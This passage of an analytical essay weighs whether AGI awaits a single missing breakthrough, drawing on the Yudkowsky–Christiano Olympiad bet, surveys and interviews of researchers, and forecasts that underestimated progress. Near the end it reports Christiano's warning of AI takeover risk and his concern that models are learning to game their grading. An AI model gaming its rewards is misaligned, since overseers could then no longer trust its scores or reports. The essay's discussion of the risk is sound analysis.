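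A believer might answer that AI needs all five ingredients and will make the leap only when it gets the last one. This is coherent, but it assumes that a system lacking one ingredient benefits little from the others. The more AI can do without the last ingredient, the harder that assumption is to defend.

To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to define the ingredient before anyone builds the new system, so that nobody could argue afterwards about whether, for example, a notebook counts as memory. They would also have to name in advance the tasks that systems without the ingredient will fail however much computing they use, and unrelated tasks that should improve soon after it is added. Other researchers could then remove the ingredient and check that the gains disappeared. Byrnes, whose candidate is the learning algorithm of the cortex, has made a bold prediction about the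 speed of the final stage, but he gives no score to track in the meantime.

Sutskever's candidate might be the easiest to test in this way. Researchers could train a model on only 100 million words, about what a child gets, and measure how well it learned school subjects, a trade and a new board game. If a single new method took such a model from incompetent to competent in all of them, that would be strong evidence for a secret sauce. If instead the amount of data needed halved every few months as researchers combined many small improvements, AI might end up learning as well as a person without anyone finding a secret sauce.

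## Forecasts, bets and surveys of researchers

A prediction can help show whether believers or doubters are right only if the two sides give it different probabilities. If a believer gives an event a 60 per cent chance and a doubter gives it 20, the odds that the believer is right triple if it happens. Good test events are hard to find because many believers expect AI to keep improving at its usual pace until someone finds the last ingredient, so until then they and the doubters make much the same predictions.

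Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding something to bet on in 2021. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including ordinary programmers making $10 million a year and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers either, and he expected people to face the risk from misaligned AI before anyone trained a model that expensive. He was willing to bet that the world economy would grow very fast before AI could end the world, but Yudkowsky could have collected his winnings only once the end was clearly near.

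Yudkowsky did agree that sharp kinks in AI's progress on programming or university-level competition mathematics would be much more likely if his view were right. The kinks would have to come from one discovery with far more impact than the transformer, not from extra computing power. Reasoning models sped up progress in these subjects in 2024, but weaker versions had come first, so they are a poor match for what he had in mind.

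### The Olympiad bet

The clearest disagreement they found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. About 8 per cent of contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

Christiano set out the terms in early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold in it under the usual time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 per cent, which Christiano treated as exactly 16. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years, meaning problem 6 unless problem 3 looked harder for a machine. Yudkowsky gave no figure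 for this.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered. OpenAI ran its own test and had three former medallists grade the proofs. An online prediction market on the question later resolved to "yes", with Christiano's agreement. Yudkowsky therefore won on the gold medal, but the event to which Christiano gave 4 per cent did not happen.

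The likelihood ratio, the probability one person gave to the outcome divided by the probability the other gave, measures how far the result should move someone who was unsure which of them to trust:

| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Ratio in Yudkowsky's favour | Even odds on Yudkowsky become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 2 | 67% |
| No gold by 2025 | 84% | 92% | 0.91 | 48% |

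A ratio of 2 is modest. If Yudkowsky had said 40 per cent, the ratio would have been 5 and he would have earned more. Christiano had invited him in advance to raise his figure for this reason.

Even a factor of 2 is probably too large an update on whose view of AI to believe. Each man had thought about the Olympiad for a few hours at most, and a good guess about contest problems doesn't show much about the structure of intelligence. One reader suggested a factor of 1.05, which would turn even odds into only 51 per cent. Christiano accepted that a very small update would be reasonable.

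He had also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast one, from about 30 per cent to 50. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Combined with his 8 per cent probability of gold, it also implies that he thought gold had about a 13 per cent chance if takeoff was going to be hard and about 6 per cent if it was not. He added that he would raise his takeoff probability by less if an AI won gold in only some years and without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

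### Why an early success need not be a jump

Suppose AI has to become 16 times better at proofs to win gold. A forecaster who expects its ability to double every year will predict gold in four years. If its ability doubles every six months instead, it will win gold in two years, and the forecast will be badly wrong even though no single step was bigger than the others.

Christiano thought the Olympiad was a poor test of continuity for a related reason. AI had almost no record on problems this hard, so nobody had a trend to extend. Companies had also invested little in proving theorems, and a neglected field can improve quickly once companies start to care about it. His argument for smooth progress applies to crowded fields, where people have already found the easy gains.

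In 2024, a pair of specialised Google DeepMind systems reached the silver standard, one point short of gold. They took up to three days on some problems, and people had to translate the questions into a formal language first. The 2025 models read the questions in ordinary English and finished within the contest's time limits. This is a large improvement for one year, but a weaker version still came first, as Christiano would expect.

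The score depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. A former contestant had anticipated this in 2022. He pointed out that five problems in the 2015 contest might suit a specialised program, which could then score 35 points without coming close to solving the sixth.

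But the 2025 models weren't specialised programs, which is the best reason to give the result more weight. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the result a big deal because general-purpose language models achieved it without tools, using methods that might improve other kinds of reasoning. It also surprised people close to the work. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei recalls that in his first week at the company he thought gold in 2025 was "really unlikely". AI's later success at research mathematics suggests that the optimists interpreted the medal better than Epoch AI did, but it doesn't show whether one idea was responsible.

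### What AI researchers expect

Unlike a bet between two people, surveys and interviews can show whether researchers in general think something is missing. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report on interviews from August and September 2025 about whether AI will automate AI research. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

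*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports on interviews that asked researchers whether there was already a fairly clear, continuous path to automated AI research or whether large obstacles remained. One company researcher described the second possibility as needing a "quantum leap". Of the 21 who answered clearly, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match the work of human researchers, and the other nine saw major obstacles. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path, while academics were more divided.

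Those nine don't all believe in a secret sauce. The sceptics in the study named several different things that AI lacked, including memory, creativity, research taste, and the ability to tell a true hypothesis from a false one. Someone can think all of these are missing and still expect researchers to supply them over ten years. A company researcher on the optimistic side perhaps came closest to describing a threshold, suggesting that self-improvement could take off once models could judge their own answers. Another company researcher complained of an "all or nothing" picture, in which somebody tries self-improvement one day and gets it working, and said the process looked much more gradual.

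Field and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds. Progress in coding came up most often, and several people mentioned METR's time horizons. Some of their suggestions are specific enough to compare with what AI has done since:

| Evidence that a participant suggested | Nearest result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Completing tasks that take a person 40 hours | Up to 27 hours, at a 50 per cent success rate |
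| Writing 10,000 lines of code without an error | A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, first about 17 million lines long |
| Training a model with 7 billion parameters with very little help | GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained another model by itself |
| Judging research ideas in an unfamiliar field | Claude Fable 5 agreed with experts about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50 |

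Most of these would show that automated research is near, but not whether it will arrive suddenly. A more relevant sign, proposed by a startup founder, is AI's abilities becoming less jagged. The founder thought this would make rapid acceleration more likely, because a model could then improve itself in every way it needed to. A secret sauce should also quickly make AI's abilities less jagged.

### The AAAI survey

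In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a larger survey in the report of its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. It included answers from 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76 per cent chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", which seems at first to support the secret sauce argument.

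People could give that answer because they think one idea is missing, because they think twenty are, or because they think AI needs a robot body. "Current approaches" is also vague. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only six months before the report came out, so one respondent might have counted reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning as a current approach while another counted it as new.

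Progress since then has partly supported the majority. Most of OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training, so anyone who meant that enlarging GPT-4 would not be enough was arguably right. But those stages built on the existing design, and within two years of the survey the resulting systems were proving famous theorems and doing a good deal of AI research. That is hard to reconcile with many sceptics' view that language models could only rearrange what people had already written. It is still unclear whether the same approach will produce AGI, but I expect far fewer than 76 per cent would call it unlikely now.

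### How likely is a sudden breakthrough?

Few people have put numbers on a jump. In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed that superintelligence was zero to two breakthroughs the size of the transformer away. In a later online discussion of that guess, one contributor who leaned towards gradual progress gave two probabilities:

- About 10 per cent that a big algorithmic breakthrough, made over about a month, takes AI from well below "very powerful" to very powerful.
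- About 40 per cent, with much uncertainty, that very powerful AI emerges while a new approach less than a year old is making progress substantially faster, perhaps only briefly.

The two cases could overlap, and the contributor didn't say whether they do. Only the month-long breakthrough resembles the jump in the secret sauce argument. In the other case, AI progress speeds up for a while and people have months to notice. The contributor's main example was reasoning models, which looked fairly continuous because OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview.

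Ten per cent is close to the 14 per cent that AI Impacts' record of past inventions would suggest. A participant in the 2021 debates started lower, at about 5 per cent, on the rough assumption that one technology in 20 has a sudden large effect, and saw no reason to raise the figure for AI. An opponent replied that the history of other inventions matters little once you know you are building something like a human mind, just as a customer in a bookshop needn't worry that most shops sell no books. The reply is fair if AGI is a different kind of thing from present AI, but the two sides dispute that.

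Another contributor to the later discussion expected growth in computing power to slow to about a third of its pace after 2028 to 2030, as money and industrial capacity ran short. Small improvements to algorithms would then slow too, because researchers need computing power to test them. If AI still couldn't automate its own research by then, a breakthrough would become a more likely route to that ability.

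### Forecasts that were too slow

People who believe the "secret sauce" argument might look for support in the many forecasts that AI has beaten. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

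Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and models reached 94 per cent by September. The revenue came from many customers, so it doesn't take a single discovery to explain why the forecast was too low. The rise in FrontierMath scores looks more like a sudden jump, but scores on any test can climb quickly once models can solve its typical problems.

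Forecasts of time horizons can fail badly even though the trend is fairly smooth. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it doubled every seven months. Extending that line would have given about 7 hours by November 2026, when the best public models reached up to 27 hours. A company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues did well with the same kind of extrapolation, but with a faster rate. The researcher assumed a doubling every four months and thought 40 hours might be five doublings away, which meant spring 2027. At METR's latest rate, models should reach 40 hours around the end of January 2027.

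The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier for a similar reason. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. They changed their forecasts because of this faster feedback, not because anyone had found a missing ingredient.

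Christiano is the clearest example of a researcher who expects gradual progress but thinks transformative AI could arrive soon. In 2022 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25 per cent, and said a gold medal might raise it to 40. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported that he had told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Models could learn to do this without a jump in capability.

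Needing a new idea would not necessarily mean that AGI is far off. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that a new paradigm could still bring AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Each advance may be harder to find than the last, but more people are looking, so the time between advances has tended to stay about the same. AI that helps with the search could shorten that time.

### How much weight expert opinion can bear

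Researchers know the technology well, and those inside companies see models before the public does, but they have little track record in forecasting AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that rewording a question can shift researchers' estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. In one large survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of that gap to the time businesses need to adopt AI, but 69 years seems a long time for businesses to adopt machines that outperform people at every task.

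The same survey's estimated date for machines outperforming people was 13 years earlier than in the previous round, held only a year before. When opinions change that fast, a survey from early 2025 is weak evidence of what researchers think at the end of 2026, let alone of what is true.

The interview sample was not random. Most invited researchers did not take part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. Even in a random sample, 12 out of 21 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 37 to 76 per cent. Field and colleagues also used an AI model, Claude, to sort the answers into categories. Participants said their colleagues tended to think as they did, so seven company researchers may amount to fewer than seven independent opinions.

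Company staff and academics each have reasons to lean one way. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and those companies benefit when investors expect great things. Academics told the interviewers that their colleagues reward scepticism and may see people who talk about an intelligence explosion as cranks. But salesmanship can't explain everything that company staff say. Field reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement that their companies could be close to automating AI research. It asks the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately controlling the pace. Employees who only wanted to sell more AI would have little reason to ask for that.

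Neither AAAI nor Field's team asked whether the next important idea will improve most skills at once, which is the question that matters most for the secret sauce argument. A useful survey would list unrelated tasks with current scores and ask researchers how many scores would rise by more than a year's usual progress within three months of the next breakthrough. Believers and doubters should give very different answers, and the scores after the breakthrough would show who was right.
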